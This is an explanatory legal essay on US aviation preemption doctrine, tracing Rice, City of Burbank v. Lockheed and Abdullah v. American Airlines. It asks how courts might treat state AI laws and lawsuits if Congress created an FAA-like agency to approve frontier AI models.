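# Aviation Preemption Law as a Guide to a Federal Frontier AI Agency

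## Preemption, aviation regulation and the proposal for an FAA for AI

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution. Congress can preempt state law by writing into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also conclude that Congress meant to preempt state law when the statute does not say so. If Congress created an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve the most capable AI models, but wrote little or nothing about state law, judges would have to decide which state AI statutes and lawsuits were preempted. Aviation law would be an obvious place for them to look, because Congress left much the same question open when it created the FAA in 1958.

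In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, proposed modeling AI regulation on the FAA. Outside testers would examine every model above a set amount of computing power, and the government could block or reverse a release. Some of the bills before Congress in late 2026 address state law, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so a statute with no provision on state law is hypothetical. It is still worth considering because a clause that displaces state rules on only a few subjects leaves judges to decide what happens to the rest.

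### Three kinds of preemption

Express preemption is preemption stated in the text of a federal statute. Aviation law has had an express preemption clause since 1978, when Congress deregulated the airlines and barred states from enforcing any law "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". In 2008, a federal appeals court used that clause to strike down New York's Passenger Bill of Rights, as the Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, recounted in *Bradshaw v. American Airlines* (2024). The clause does not bar ordinary injury claims. In the Tenth Circuit's *Day v. SkyWest Airlines* (2022), a passenger said that a flight attendant had carelessly hit her with a beverage cart. The court let her sue because such a claim is not "related to" an airline's service in the sense Congress intended.

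The other two kinds are implied, meaning judges infer them from what Congress did. Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both the state rule and federal law, or when the state rule obstructs the federal law's purpose. For example, a state law requiring pilots to stay at an altitude that a federal controller had told them to leave would fail on the first ground. Conflict preemption displaces only the conflicting rule and leaves the rest of the state's law on the subject in force.

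Field preemption reaches much further. When a court concludes that federal law occupies a whole subject, every state rule on that subject is preempted, including rules that match the federal ones. New Mexico lost a case on this ground in 2010. A passenger who had been drinking on a flight caused a fatal road accident on his way home from the airport, and a state agency ordered the airline to stop serving alcohol in New Mexico unless it complied with the state's liquor law. The agency then declined to extend the airline's temporary license because its staff training fell short of the state's requirements. The Tenth Circuit held that serving alcohol on board belongs to the field of aviation safety, which federal regulation occupies, so New Mexico could not apply its liquor law there. The airline did not have to show that the state's training rules conflicted with any particular federal rule.

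If Congress created an AI agency without addressing preemption in the statute, express preemption would not apply. Conflict preemption would remove state rules one at a time, with each conflict argued separately. Field preemption could remove them together, so most of the uncertainty about such an agency is about whether a court would find a preempted field and how broadly it would define that field.

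### The Rice test

The test courts still use for field preemption comes from a dispute about grain warehouses. A grain dealer named Rice complained to the Illinois Commerce Commission that certain warehouse operators charged unreasonable rates, favored some customers over others and kept unsafe buildings. The operators held federal licenses and replied that the state no longer had any authority over them.

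In *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court applied what lawyers call the presumption against preemption. When Congress legislates on a subject that states have traditionally regulated, courts assume that the federal statute leaves the "historic police powers of the States" (their general authority to protect health, safety and welfare) in place unless displacing them was "the clear and manifest purpose of Congress". The Court listed several kinds of evidence that can overcome this presumption. Federal regulation may be so pervasive that a judge can reasonably infer Congress left no room for the states to add to it. The federal interest may be so dominant that federal law excludes state law on the same subject. The aim of the federal statute and the obligations it imposes may also show that Congress intended to displace state law. Finally, the state's policy may produce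 a result that conflicts with the federal objective, which is close to what lawyers now call conflict preemption. The Court acknowledged that whether Congress has displaced state law is often a "perplexing" question.

The warehouses won most of the case. Congress had adopted a policy on nine of the matters in Rice's complaint, from rates to the condition of the buildings. Illinois could not add requirements on those matters, even if its rules were compatible with the federal ones and even though the federal scheme was more modest. Illinois kept its authority over three other matters that the federal statute did not address: the warehouses' contracts with affiliated companies, their contracts with other utilities and their issues of securities.

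Rice is an awkward precedent for arguing that a federal AI statute would displace state law even if it did not mention preemption, because Congress had amended the warehouse statute in 1931 to say that the Secretary of Agriculture's power over licensed warehouses "shall be exclusive". The Court said that if Congress had merely deleted the old wording that subordinated the federal statute to state law, there would have been a strong case for preserving state regulation except where it conflicted with the federal scheme. Justice Felix Frankfurter, dissenting with one colleague, would have allowed any state regulation that did not interfere with the Secretary's work, despite the word "exclusive". Yet two of the signs of preemption in the Court's test, pervasive regulation and a dominant federal interest, do not depend on particular wording, and several courts have found field preemption in aviation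 without an exclusivity clause.

How much the presumption would help a state also depends on how a judge describes the subject being regulated. States have always regulated injury to residents and fraud on consumers, but none has a long tradition of regulating frontier model development. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) draw a similar line on policy grounds in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* They say states have traditional advantages in regulating many uses of AI, such as mortgage decisions and self-driving cars, and see the strongest case for federal rules in model development, which they regard as a national industry.

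### Negligence, the standard of care and the state remedy

An AI agency might displace lawsuits as well as state legislation. The aviation cases depend on an easily missed distinction within lawsuits.

Most injury claims in the United States arise under state law. The most familiar is negligence, which requires the person suing to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused real harm. The standard of care, meaning the conduct required to avoid a finding of negligence, is ordinarily what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances. A state can set a higher standard for some businesses. Oklahoma, for example, requires companies that carry the public to use "the utmost care and diligence".

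The state remedy is the right to sue and recover damages under state law. A court can keep that remedy but have the jury measure the defendant's conduct against a federal standard. Courts that find preemption under federal aviation law generally do this, according to Corwin's *The Case for Federal Preemption of the Negligence Standard of Care*. Federal law supplies the duty, and state law still governs breach, causation and damages. Corwin, who wrote the paper as a law student in 2025, favors this approach and wants courts to extend it to aircraft maintenance.

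*Bradshaw* shows how a federal standard of care can operate alongside state remedies. In June 2020, a regional jet flying from Asheville, North Carolina, to Dallas lost cabin pressure, and the captain descended quickly to 10,000 feet before telling the passengers what had happened. Two of them sued in Oklahoma, claiming that he should have warned them of the danger and should not have descended so far. The Tenth Circuit replaced Oklahoma's "utmost care" standard with an FAA rule that forbids operating an aircraft in a "careless or reckless manner" that endangers other people or their property. The passengers could still seek damages under Oklahoma law, but they lost because the crew had followed emergency procedures approved by the FAA and the manufacturer, and nothing in the record suggested carelessness.

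The passengers might well have lost under Oklahoma's rule too. By the airlines' account, the passengers had not questioned any witnesses under oath before trial and had no expert to testify that the crew flew carelessly. But the gap between "utmost care" and "careless or reckless" is wide, and it could decide the outcome of a closer case.

Damages are also easier to reconcile with federal control than court orders are. Residents near a New Orleans hospital sued after it moved its helicopter pad to the top of a new tower. According to the case summary in Justia's *Aviation* (2026), the trial judge held that FAA regulations preempted any permanent order to move the pad, but let the residents' claims for general nuisance damages go to trial. The appeals court dismissed the residents' appeal in July 2026 for lack of jurisdiction, so no higher court has endorsed the distinction in that case. A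 court hearing a suit over an AI model could face the same choice between ordering the model withdrawn and awarding damages for the harm it did.

### How the FAA controls aviation

Courts applying the Rice test look at how pervasive federal regulation is, so the details of what the FAA does matter legally. Federal control began in 1926, when Congress assigned a branch of the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft and set traffic rules. By the 1950s, jets had raised airliner speeds from about 180 to 480 miles per hour and air traffic had doubled. A series of fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft, which flew under separate rules, led Congress to pass the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 (the "Aviation Act") and create the agency that became the FAA.

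A manufacturer first applies for a type certificate, which the FAA issues once it finds that the new aircraft's design meets the safety standards for its category. Engines and propellers also need type certificates. The manufacturer then needs a production certificate, for which the FAA checks whether the factory's quality system will produce aircraft that match the approved design. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it conforms to the type certificate and is safe to operate. If the FAA later finds an unsafe condition, it issues a mandatory airworthiness directive.

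Certified aircraft also need certified people to fly and maintain them. Pilots must meet training and testing requirements, and their certificates specify which types of aircraft they may fly and whether they may fly on instruments. Mechanics and repair stations also hold certificates, and FAA rules prescribe the methods they use. Airlines need certificates to operate, with one set of rules for scheduled services and another for charter flights. General operating rules, including the "careless or reckless" rule that decided *Bradshaw*, apply to flying generally.

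The last layer of regulation covers the navigable airspace. The FAA decides how aircraft may use it and manages more than 50,000 flights a day through air traffic control. In 1944, before the Aviation Act existed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that "Planes do not wander about in the sky like vagrant clouds" but move only with federal permission and federally certified crews. The FAA enforces its rules through field and regional offices, and has about 45,000 employees and a budget of roughly $24 billion.

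The kind of pre-release test Amodei proposed corresponds most closely to the FAA's type certificate. His outline also includes security requirements for developers and prompt reports of safety incidents, but nothing like a license for each person who operates a model or a controller who directs the model while it runs. If pervasiveness depends on how many stages of an activity federal rules cover, a new AI agency's regulation would initially be much less pervasive than the FAA's.

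The Aviation Act's main provisions on state law, along with the 1978 airline clause, are in title 49 of the US Code.

| Section | Function |
|---|---|
| 44701 | Safety rules, which the statute describes as minimum standards |
| 44704 | Type, production and airworthiness certificates |
| 40103 | Control of the navigable airspace |
| 40120(c) | Savings clause, which preserves other legal remedies |
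| 41112(a) | Insurance that airlines must carry for people injured by the operation or maintenance of aircraft |
| 41713(b)(1) | Ban on state laws related to airline prices, routes and services |

The Aviation Act has no general clause preempting state safety law, so any preemption of state air safety rules must be implied, as the Tenth Circuit noted in *Bradshaw*. Two provisions in the table fit badly with complete federal preemption. One preserves other remedies, and the other requires airlines to insure against injury claims, which would make little sense if no one could bring such claims. Knight Nicastro's *What can airlines learn from the case of Day v. SkyWest?*, a law firm's account of the ruling, reports that the court in *Day* used the insurance requirement in this way when it held that the 1978 clause did not preempt injury claims. Courts disagree about how far the savings clause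 and the phrase "minimum standards" limit implied preemption.

In 1973, in *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal*, the Supreme Court held that federal regulation of aircraft noise preempted a city's ban on nighttime jet takeoffs. It has not decided whether federal law supplies the standard of care in lawsuits over air accidents. The engine maker Avco (2019) asked it to rule on a related question, whether the Aviation Act preempts state claims over defective design, but the Court declined to hear the case in 2020. Corwin counts four approaches among the federal appeals courts, ranging from preemption of all aviation safety to no preemption.

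That still appears to be the position at the start of December 2026. The Court's recent aviation cases have concerned other areas of law. In October it declined to hear a suit over a teenager's death on an airliner, which depended on a treaty about international flights (Chiem, 2026, *Justices Skip American Airlines Teen In-Flight Death Suit*). The case it scheduled for December 1 is a constitutional challenge over a seized Cessna (Ryan, 2026, *Supreme Court Takes Up Seized Cessna Case Tuesday*). A preemption ruling in May could be mistaken for an aviation case because it involved the Federal Aviation Administration Authorization Act, but the dispute was about freight brokers and trucks (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC*).

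Lower courts still decide case by case where federal preemption ends. Curley (2026) reported in *FAA Doesn't Preempt Duty In JetBlue Deplaning Injury Suit* that in March 2026 a magistrate judge in Illinois let a woman pursue state claims against JetBlue for an injury she said she suffered while leaving the aircraft. The judge reasoned that the federal standard of care stops applying once the plane has landed.

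## City of Burbank v. Lockheed: the airport curfew case

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal, Inc.* (1973) is the leading case on implied preemption in aviation. The case grew out of noise complaints at Hollywood-Burbank Airport, near Los Angeles. A private company, Lockheed Air Terminal, owned the airport, whereas state or local governments owned nearly every other airport with scheduled airline service. Jets began to use Hollywood-Burbank regularly in about 1965, and flights passed over houses at both ends of both runways. From 1967 the head of the airport's FAA control tower issued a series of orders about which runways jets should use. Under the last order, issued in September 1969, controllers were to send jets out to the west at night where possible, because fewer people lived close to that end of the runway, but pilots did not have to comply.

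In March 1970 the city council went further and made it unlawful for a "pure jet" (one without propellers) to take off between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., or for the airport's operator to allow it. Emergency flights could leave if the police watch commander approved. The curfew stopped little flying. According to the facts both sides admitted in *Lockheed Air Terminal, Inc. v. City of Burbank* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970), it affected one regularly scheduled flight, a Pacific Southwest Airlines jet that left for San Diego at 11:30 every Sunday night and never flew outside California. At least three corporate jets a week had also been leaving during those hours. A charter flight for another Lockheed company left at 6:40 every weekday morning, and the city let it continue by treating it as an emergency.

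### The rulings below

Lockheed and the airline sued in May 1970, and the scheduled airlines' trade association joined them. The district judge struck down the curfew on every ground they offered. He found field preemption, conflict preemption, and an excessive burden on interstate commerce, which the Constitution can forbid even where Congress has not legislated.

In *Lockheed Air Terminal, Inc. v. City of Burbank* (1972), the Ninth Circuit affirmed on preemption alone. It explained that the FAA has to weigh safety, efficiency, technological progress, national defense and the environment against each other, and that a city that cared mostly about one of these could upset the balance. The court used this point to distinguish the city's best precedent, *Huron Portland Cement Co. v. Detroit* (1960), in which the Supreme Court had let Detroit enforce its smoke code against ships whose boilers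 federal inspectors had approved. Federal boiler inspection addressed only dangers at sea, so it did not overlap with Detroit's rule on air pollution. Under *Huron*, federal approval of a machine does not by itself stop a city from regulating how the machine affects people nearby.

California, which supported Burbank, pointed to the Aviation Act's savings clause. The Ninth Circuit accepted that such a clause counts against preemption unless preemption is "unavoidable", but held that it was unavoidable here. Only two of the three judges joined that holding, while the third, Judge Browning, agreed only that the curfew conflicted with the tower chief's runway order. The order described its procedures as reducing noise to the "lowest practicable minimum", and the court took this as an FAA decision that anything stricter was impracticable. That is a lot to infer from a local order that pilots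 were free to ignore. The Supreme Court later declined to rule on that point.

### The United States changes sides

The FAA had filed briefs against the curfew in both lower courts. After the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, the Transportation and Justice Departments studied the legislative history in detail and concluded that the FAA had been wrong. At oral argument in February 1973, Deputy Solicitor General Daniel Friedman admitted that the government's earlier discussion of preemption had almost no analysis of that history. One Justice called the change of position a complete "confession of error" and suggested it was a little unfair to the lower courts.

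Friedman argued that the federal government controlled aircraft in flight, but that a city could still deal with noise at the airport itself. Congress could forbid local curfews, and might have given the FAA power to do so, but neither had acted. However, he conceded that federal law preempted local "airspace management", which seriously damaged the city's case.

On May 14, 1973, three years after the suit began, the Court ruled against the city by five votes to four. Justice William O. Douglas wrote for the majority, joined by Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justices William Brennan, Harry Blackmun and Lewis Powell. Justice William Rehnquist dissented, joined by Justices Potter Stewart, Byron White and Thurgood Marshall. The majority rejected the position of the United States, which had told the Court that federal law left room for the curfew.

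### Airspace and the curfew

Douglas began with the government's concession that federal law alone governs airspace management. He called it "fatal" because federal law would then preempt the curfew if a curfew is a form of airspace management. To show that it is, he relied on the district court's findings about what would happen if cities across the country adopted curfews. Airlines would bunch their flights into the hours just before the deadline, worsening congestion and increasing noise during the part of the evening when it annoyed people most. Warren Christopher, representing the airport and the airlines, argued that the country's time zones would multiply the effect on schedules.

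Although the case involved one Sunday flight and a few corporate jets, the finding concerned a nationwide wave of curfews. Rehnquist objected to this way of reasoning when he discussed the separate commerce ruling. He argued that a court should evaluate the facts of each case and not "a predicted proliferation of possibilities". He agreed that Congress meant to preempt state regulation of aircraft in flight, but said the Burbank ordinance dealt only with the hours at which an airport was available. Senator Mike Monroney, the author of the 1958 Act, had told a hearing that the FAA would not control the "ground space" of airports.

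Douglas concluded that if many cities set their own takeoff hours, they would severely limit the FAA's flexibility and make it harder to schedule flights safely. Under a practice called flow control, the FAA limits the number of aircraft that may enter a busy area and holds others on the ground until there is room. The Los Angeles center had already held planes at Burbank this way. Twenty-one regional centers managed traffic independently until April 1970, when the FAA created a central facility because no single region knew enough about the whole system. Douglas also quoted the FAA's 1960 decision to reject a similar night restriction at Los Angeles, on the ground that closing airports at certain hours could disrupt air travel everywhere.

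The argument about air traffic flow control is probably the strongest part of the majority opinion, because it identifies a federal operation that local rules would interfere with. But it depends on the FAA directing traffic from hour to hour. An agency that only approved designs would have no equivalent operation to protect.

A comment in the *N.Y.U. Review of Law and Social Change*, titled *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal, Inc*, criticized the weight Douglas gave to the phrase "airspace management". It found no sign in the congressional debates that Congress attached special force to a difference between managing airspace and controlling it.

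### Noise and the aircraft

Douglas drew his next premise from two earlier disputes near what is now Kennedy Airport in New York. The village of Cedarhurst had banned low flights over its territory, and in 1956 a federal appeals court held that federal control of the airspace preempted the ban. The town of Hempstead then tried to avoid the same result by limiting noise at ground level instead of flights. In 1967 Judge Dooling rejected the distinction, writing that "the aircraft and its noise are indivisible". Hempstead's limit would have kept planes out of the lower air, because they could not fly there without exceeding it.

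Burbank's lawyers had tried a third approach, presenting the curfew as a rule about land use inside the city. Douglas quoted Dooling and treated the curfew like the earlier ordinances. Rehnquist thought *Hempstead* was different because Hempstead had tried to regulate planes flying overhead from an airport outside its boundaries. Burbank's ordinance did not deal with flights over the city.

Douglas also drew on Justice Jackson's 1944 statement that planes do not wander like "vagrant clouds". Jackson described federal control as "intensive and exclusive" and said it began the moment a plane taxied onto a runway, which suited a case about takeoffs. Courts have long quoted the passage in aviation cases, but it comes from *Northwest Airlines v. Minnesota*, a dispute over whether a state could tax an airline's whole fleet. Jackson wrote only for himself and voted with the state.

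Christopher had made a similar point at oral argument by describing a flight from Burbank to San Francisco. The FAA certified the plane and its crew, stored the flight plan, assigned the runway, cleared the pilot to taxi and take off, and followed the plane from one control center to the next. A Justice replied that the ships in the Detroit case had needed federal licenses too. Christopher answered that Congress had told the FAA to consider the environment as well as safety, while the ship inspectors looked only at safety. His answer shows that he could not win by pointing to federal licensing alone.

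### The Noise Control Act

Congress first gave the FAA a specific duty to control aircraft noise in 1968. Under the Noise Control Act of 1972, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would propose noise rules, and the FAA had to publish them, hold a hearing, and then adopt them, modify them or explain why it refused. President Nixon signed the law in October 1972, seven months after the Ninth Circuit had ruled. Douglas nevertheless put it at the center of his opinion, writing that it "reaffirms and reinforces" full federal control over aircraft noise.

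The 1972 Act had no clause preempting local rules on aircraft noise. The Senate had passed a version with one, but that version never went before the House. Committees in both chambers had said the bill would not change the existing division of authority among federal, state and local governments.

Douglas thought these disclaimers did not help the city because federal law had already displaced local control. He relied on a 1968 letter in which Transportation Secretary Alan Boyd told the Senate that federal law preempted noise regulation "insofar as it involves controlling the flight of aircraft". Boyd wrote that the new law would not change this and that states would still be unable to control noise by regulating flight. The Senate committee adopted his view. Douglas also cited two statements from the 1972 debates. Representative Harley Staggers, who managed the bill in the House, said he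 wanted to stop cities and states from passing their own noise regulations. Senator John Tunney listed curfews among the measures the EPA might propose.

Rehnquist drew the opposite conclusion from the same record. If the 1972 Act left the law on preemption unchanged, the Court had to find preemption in the 1958 or 1968 law, and he found it in neither. Congress had not been concerned with aircraft noise in 1958. A House committee report from the early 1960s described local authorities as having the police power to protect residents from aircraft noise until the federal government acted, and noted that some airport operators already limited their hours. The 1968 law addressed noise "at its source", meaning the design of engines and airframes. Boyd's letter covered "controlling the flight of aircraft", which to Rehnquist did not include closing a runway at night.

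Rehnquist also gave little weight to the remarks by Staggers and Tunney. Individual members' statements in debate are weak evidence of what Congress as a whole intended, and these statements contradicted the committees' written reports. Courts generally prefer committee reports, so Rehnquist had the stronger argument on this point.

*Federal Pre-emption and Airport Noise Control*, a 1974 note in the *Urban Law Annual*, found support for both sides in the legislative history but defended the result. It argued that the committees' disclaimers probably referred to local zoning around airports, not to rules affecting flight. It also argued, against the dissent, that implied preemption would not exist if judges could find preemption only where Congress had expressed that intention.

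### Powers without many rules

The Aviation Act requires the FAA to balance safety against efficiency and to protect people on the ground, and any noise rule must be consistent with the "highest degree of safety". Douglas finally reasoned that, because these aims depend on one another, Congress's objectives require "a uniform and exclusive system of federal regulation". He acknowledged that control of noise is "deep-seated in the police power of the States", and that no one yet knew how to remedy aircraft noise for the many people living with it. But he concluded that only Congress could give states and cities a share in the planning.

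Rehnquist started from the presumption against preemption, because noise had traditionally been a local concern. He urged caution because Congress can override a court that wrongly upholds a local law, but a state can do nothing to repair a wrong finding of preemption. That argument applies well beyond airports. He also thought the majority left cities with larger powers than the one it took from Burbank, which was to stop a few jets at night. A city could still refuse the zoning for a new airport because of noise, or close an airport it owned.

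The weakest point in the majority opinion may be the claim that federal noise regulation was pervasive. Nicholas Yost, arguing for California, told the Justices that the federal government had "just barely stepped onto the edge of that field". It had done nothing about zoning near airports or total noise exposure. A senator estimated that its noise standards for certifying new types of aircraft would cover 18.6 percent of aircraft by 1975. Douglas wrote in his own footnotes that the FAA had set noise standards for new subsonic jets but had given only advance notice of a rule for airline fleets, and that the EPA's first proposals were not due for another two months.

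The Court used "pervasive" to describe the control that Congress had *vested* in the two agencies, more than the rules they had written. A developer could therefore cite *Burbank* to argue that a new AI agency's broad powers were enough to preempt state law, even before the agency had written many rules. A state could answer that the FAA had already been running the country's air traffic for over a decade when the Court decided the case.

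### Footnote 14 and the proprietor exception

The second half of Boyd's letter said that the 1968 law would not affect the rights of a state or local agency "as the proprietor of an airport". Such owners could refuse aircraft because of their noise as long as they did not discriminate. This was partly a matter of fairness, because an owner that had to pay for noise had a good claim to some control over it. In *Griggs v. Allegheny County* (1962), the Supreme Court had held that the county that owned the airport, not the federal government, had to compensate a man after planes passed about 11 feet above his chimney.

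Burbank did not own its airport. In footnote 14, Douglas wrote that the case concerned the city's police power and that the Court was not deciding what limits applied to a city acting as an airport's proprietor. He noted that the two roles often belong to different governments. Cincinnati's main airport, for example, is in Kentucky.

Rehnquist found the distinction hard to believe. As far as he could tell, Hollywood-Burbank was the only private airport in the country with federally certified airline service. If public owners could impose curfews and other local governments could not, Congress had in effect exempted nearly every airport except this one. He would have respected the distinction if Congress had enacted it, but it appeared only in a letter and a committee report.

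The *Urban Law Annual* note predicted that cities which owned airports would do no better than Burbank. It cited San Diego, which had dropped a curfew plan in the 1960s after the FAA warned that the plan would violate the terms of a federal grant. The prediction was wrong. By 1976 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had twice upheld noise limits at municipal airports, and the subtitle of the Environmental Law Reporter's *Airport Noise Regulation Reconsidered* (1976) called footnote 14 "The Footnote that May Swallow Burbank". In one of the two cases, *National Aviation v. City of Hayward* (1976), the challengers argued that the Noise Control Act preempted the city's ordinance, a question on which *Burbank* was the leading case.

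In *British Airways Board v. Port Authority of New York* (1977), the Second Circuit considered a ban on the supersonic Concorde at Kennedy Airport. The court accepted that the airport's proprietor could set noise rules if they were reasonable and did not discriminate. Later that year, the court ended the ban because the Port Authority had taken too long to settle on a noise standard.

Other courts applied the same test. In 1979 a federal judge upheld a night curfew, noise limits and a ban on helicopter training at Santa Monica's city-owned airport but overturned its complete ban on jets, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Santa Monica Airport Association v. City of Santa Monica* (1979). In 1988 a federal judge struck down Long Beach's cap of 32 commercial flights a day, calling it "arbitrary, unreasonable and discriminatory", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Ordinance Limiting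 Flights Struck Down*.

Only an airport's proprietor can use the exception. San Diego's port district barred airline takeoffs and landings between midnight and 6 a.m. California excused the airport from the state's noise standards on the condition that the district lengthen this curfew. In *San Diego Unified Port Dist. v. Gianturco* (1981), the Ninth Circuit ruled against the state because California did not own the airport, and ordering the owner to impose a longer curfew was police-power regulation of the kind that *Burbank* forbids.

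Congress narrowed the exception with the Airport Noise and Capacity Act of 1990, after restrictions it called "uncoordinated and inconsistent" had spread from airport to airport. Under that law, an owner that wants to restrict Stage 3 aircraft, the quietest class at the time, needs either the agreement of the airlines and other operators or the FAA's approval. A public authority representing Burbank, Glendale and Pasadena, which had bought the Burbank airport, later proposed a curfew from 10 p.m. to 6:59 a.m. As FAA (2009) explained, the proposal needed the agency's approval because it would restrict Stage 3 aircraft. The FAA refused. Residents now had an airport owner that wanted a curfew, but this time a procedure set by statute prevented it.

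### The reach of the decision

In *Burbank*, the Supreme Court held that a state or city may not use its police power to control aircraft noise by limiting flights. The majority did not discuss the savings clause, which had troubled the Ninth Circuit, and it did not rule on the commerce question. The case involved no crash, injured passenger or claim of defective aircraft design. The decision also did not end the right to compensation in *Griggs*, so people near an airport could still sue its owner for the lost use of their land.

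Rehnquist's dissent has become useful to defendants in accident cases because it said that in 1958 Congress wanted to "regulate federally all aspects of air safety". The majority and the dissent therefore both seemed to accept a dominant federal role in safety, and from 1999 some appeals courts extended *Burbank* to the standard of care in injury suits. But Rehnquist was describing what Congress had set out to regulate, and in the same opinion he refused to treat a broad federal power over noise as a ban on local rules. He also had no reason to consider whether a jury could apply state negligence law after an accident.

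The Supreme Court soon became more reluctant to infer preemption from the amount of federal regulation. In *New York State Department of Social Services v. Dublino*, decided a month after *Burbank*, the Court refused to hold that a detailed federal work program displaced New York's work rules for people on welfare. Justice Powell, who had been in the *Burbank* majority, wrote that complex problems often call for complex federal laws, but that Congress does not necessarily intend those laws to be the only ones. In *Hillsborough County v. Automated Medical Laboratories* (1985), the Court unanimously let a Florida county regulate blood plasma centers that already had to follow detailed federal rules. Justice Marshall, one of the *Burbank* dissenters, warned that if comprehensive rules were enough to preempt state law, almost any agency would displace it as soon as the agency entered a field.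 The Court also gave great weight to the Food and Drug Administration's statement that it did not intend to preempt local rules, though it had given little weight to a similar assurance from the government in *Burbank*.

The Court still recognizes field preemption. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), it struck down Washington State's rules on the training and operation of oil tanker crews and declined to apply the presumption against preemption to a subject with a long history of federal regulation. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), it held that federal law occupies the field of registering foreign nationals. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), however, the Court described cases in which Congress has left no room for state law as "rare".

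## Abdullah v. American Airlines: federal standard of care, state damages

*Burbank* was a dispute over a city's rule about takeoffs. In *Abdullah v. American Airlines, Inc.* (1999), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit applied *Burbank*'s reasoning to lawsuits by injured passengers. The court held that federal law occupies the entire field of aviation safety, so a jury must judge an airline's conduct by federal standards, but that passengers can still recover damages under state law. An AI developer that wanted a federal agency's rules to replace state negligence standards would probably start with this case.

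### Flight 1473

On August 28, 1991, American Airlines Flight 1473 was flying from New York to San Juan, Puerto Rico, when the first officer noticed a weather system ahead. He turned on the seatbelt sign and told the flight attendants that the ride could get choppy in ten minutes. Nobody told the passengers, and the pilot did not change course. The turbulence seriously injured a number of people, some with their seatbelts fastened and some without.

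Khaled Abdullah and other passengers sued in federal court in the US Virgin Islands, where territorial law takes the place of state law. They argued that the crew should have taken reasonable precautions to avoid the storm and given a proper warning. According to Quimbee's *Abdullah v. American Airlines*, a summary for law students, the judge told the jury to apply a reasonableness standard from the territory's common law, which is law that judges develop through their decisions. In August 1995 the jury found American liable and the passengers not at fault, and awarded four of them more than $2 million in total.

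American then argued that federal law had displaced the territory's safety standards. In *Abdullah v. American Airlines, Inc.* (1997), Judge Raymond Finch of the District Court of the Virgin Islands agreed and ordered a new trial, because the jury had heard evidence about standards of care that did not come from federal law. A year earlier, American had made the same argument in a related case in New York, and a federal judge had rejected it. To avoid a second trial on liability, the parties in New York agreed to accept the result from the Virgin Islands.

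Finch let the passengers appeal before the new trial. He asked the Third Circuit whether federal law preempts the standards for air safety, and whether it still preserves damages under state and territorial law. The court answered yes to both. But it thought Finch's version of the federal standard was too narrow, and told him to compare the 1995 evidence and jury instructions with a broader one. If they were consistent with the broader standard, he was to reinstate the verdict, so American could still have to pay the $2 million even though it had won on preemption.

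### From Burbank to the whole field

The Third Circuit began with what Congress wanted in 1958. A Senate committee had reported that the federal government bore "virtually complete responsibility" for promoting and supervising aviation. According to a House report, the new agency's head would have "full responsibility and authority" over safety rules. The report also reprinted a letter calling for "one agency alone" to issue them. The FAA had since written rules about who may fly, what pilots must check before departure and when they must end a flight.

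The Tenth Circuit had found the same history less helpful in *Cleveland v. Piper Aircraft Corporation* (1993), a suit over the design of a small plane. It observed that the 1958 Act had given safety duties to a second agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board. Congress had stressed that airlines kept some responsibility, and it had not addressed what remained for the states.

The Third Circuit next read *Burbank* as a ruling about safety. In its view, the Supreme Court had held that Congress showed an intent to preempt aviation safety when it put control of aviation in one agency, and even Justice Rehnquist's dissent agreed. This reading overstates *Burbank*, which was a case about noise. Nobody argued the point about airspace management because the federal government had conceded it.

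The court also drew on rulings about single subjects. In *French v. Pan Am Express* (1989), the First Circuit held that a state's law on employee drug testing could not apply to pilots, because federal law left no room for state rules about who is fit to fly. In *Kohr v. Allegheny Airlines* (1974), the Seventh Circuit applied federal law to the parties' liabilities after a mid-air collision. Other courts found that federal law preempted local rules on flight paths and aircraft noise. The Third Circuit inferred from these rulings that federal law preempts the general field of aviation safety. It thought it "illogical" for federal law to control pilot licensing but not how pilots use the skill the license certifies.

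That step is less secure than the court suggested. Most of the earlier cases concerned rules that set requirements for airlines or pilots in advance, and licensing also determines in advance who may fly. A jury in a negligence suit decides afterward who should pay for an injury. The Tenth Circuit had already distinguished *French* because it did not involve an injury claim. If Congress created an AI agency that approved models before release, a court following *Abdullah* could extend federal control from the approval to how carefully the developer must behave afterward. A court following *Cleveland* would want more evidence that Congress intended that extension.

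### The "careless or reckless" rule

The Third Circuit adopted 14 C.F.R. 91.13(a) as the broader standard. This FAA rule, which later determined the outcome of *Bradshaw*, bans "careless or reckless" flying that endangers other people or their property. Its wording had not changed as of August 2026, according to *Careless or reckless operation* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

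Under *Abdullah*, a court first looks for specific federal rules on the conduct in question. One of the two rules for turbulence required the crew to light the seatbelt sign for takeoff, landing, any movement on the ground, and whenever else the pilot in command considered it necessary. The other required passengers to keep their belts fastened while the sign was on. If no specific rule covers what happened, the court applies 91.13(a), the general ban on careless or reckless operation. Even if specific rules apply, the jury still considers whether the crew's overall conduct was careless or reckless, so an airline can follow every specific rule and still lose. Experts may testify about safe practice to help the jury decide.

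Section 91.13(a) was also important to the argument for field preemption. Specific rules never cover everything, so a state could say that its negligence law merely filled the gaps. With 91.13(a) in place, the court could answer that there were none. But field preemption depends on what Congress intended, and the FAA, not Congress, wrote 91.13(a). A future AI agency could adopt an equally short rule against careless deployment of a model, which would give developers the same argument against state negligence law even if the agency had written few specific rules.

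### The Abdullah facts before a jury

The table uses a hypothetical second trial on the same facts to show how the standard changed. It compares the territory's reasonable-care standard with two versions of a federal standard. One version counts only specific FAA rules, and the other, which is the Third Circuit's, also applies section 91.13(a).

| At trial | Reasonable care | Specific FAA rules only | Specific rules and 91.13(a) |
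|---|---|---|---|
| What passengers must prove | A reasonably careful crew would have warned them or avoided the storm | The crew broke a particular rule | The crew broke a particular rule, or flew carelessly or recklessly and endangered them |
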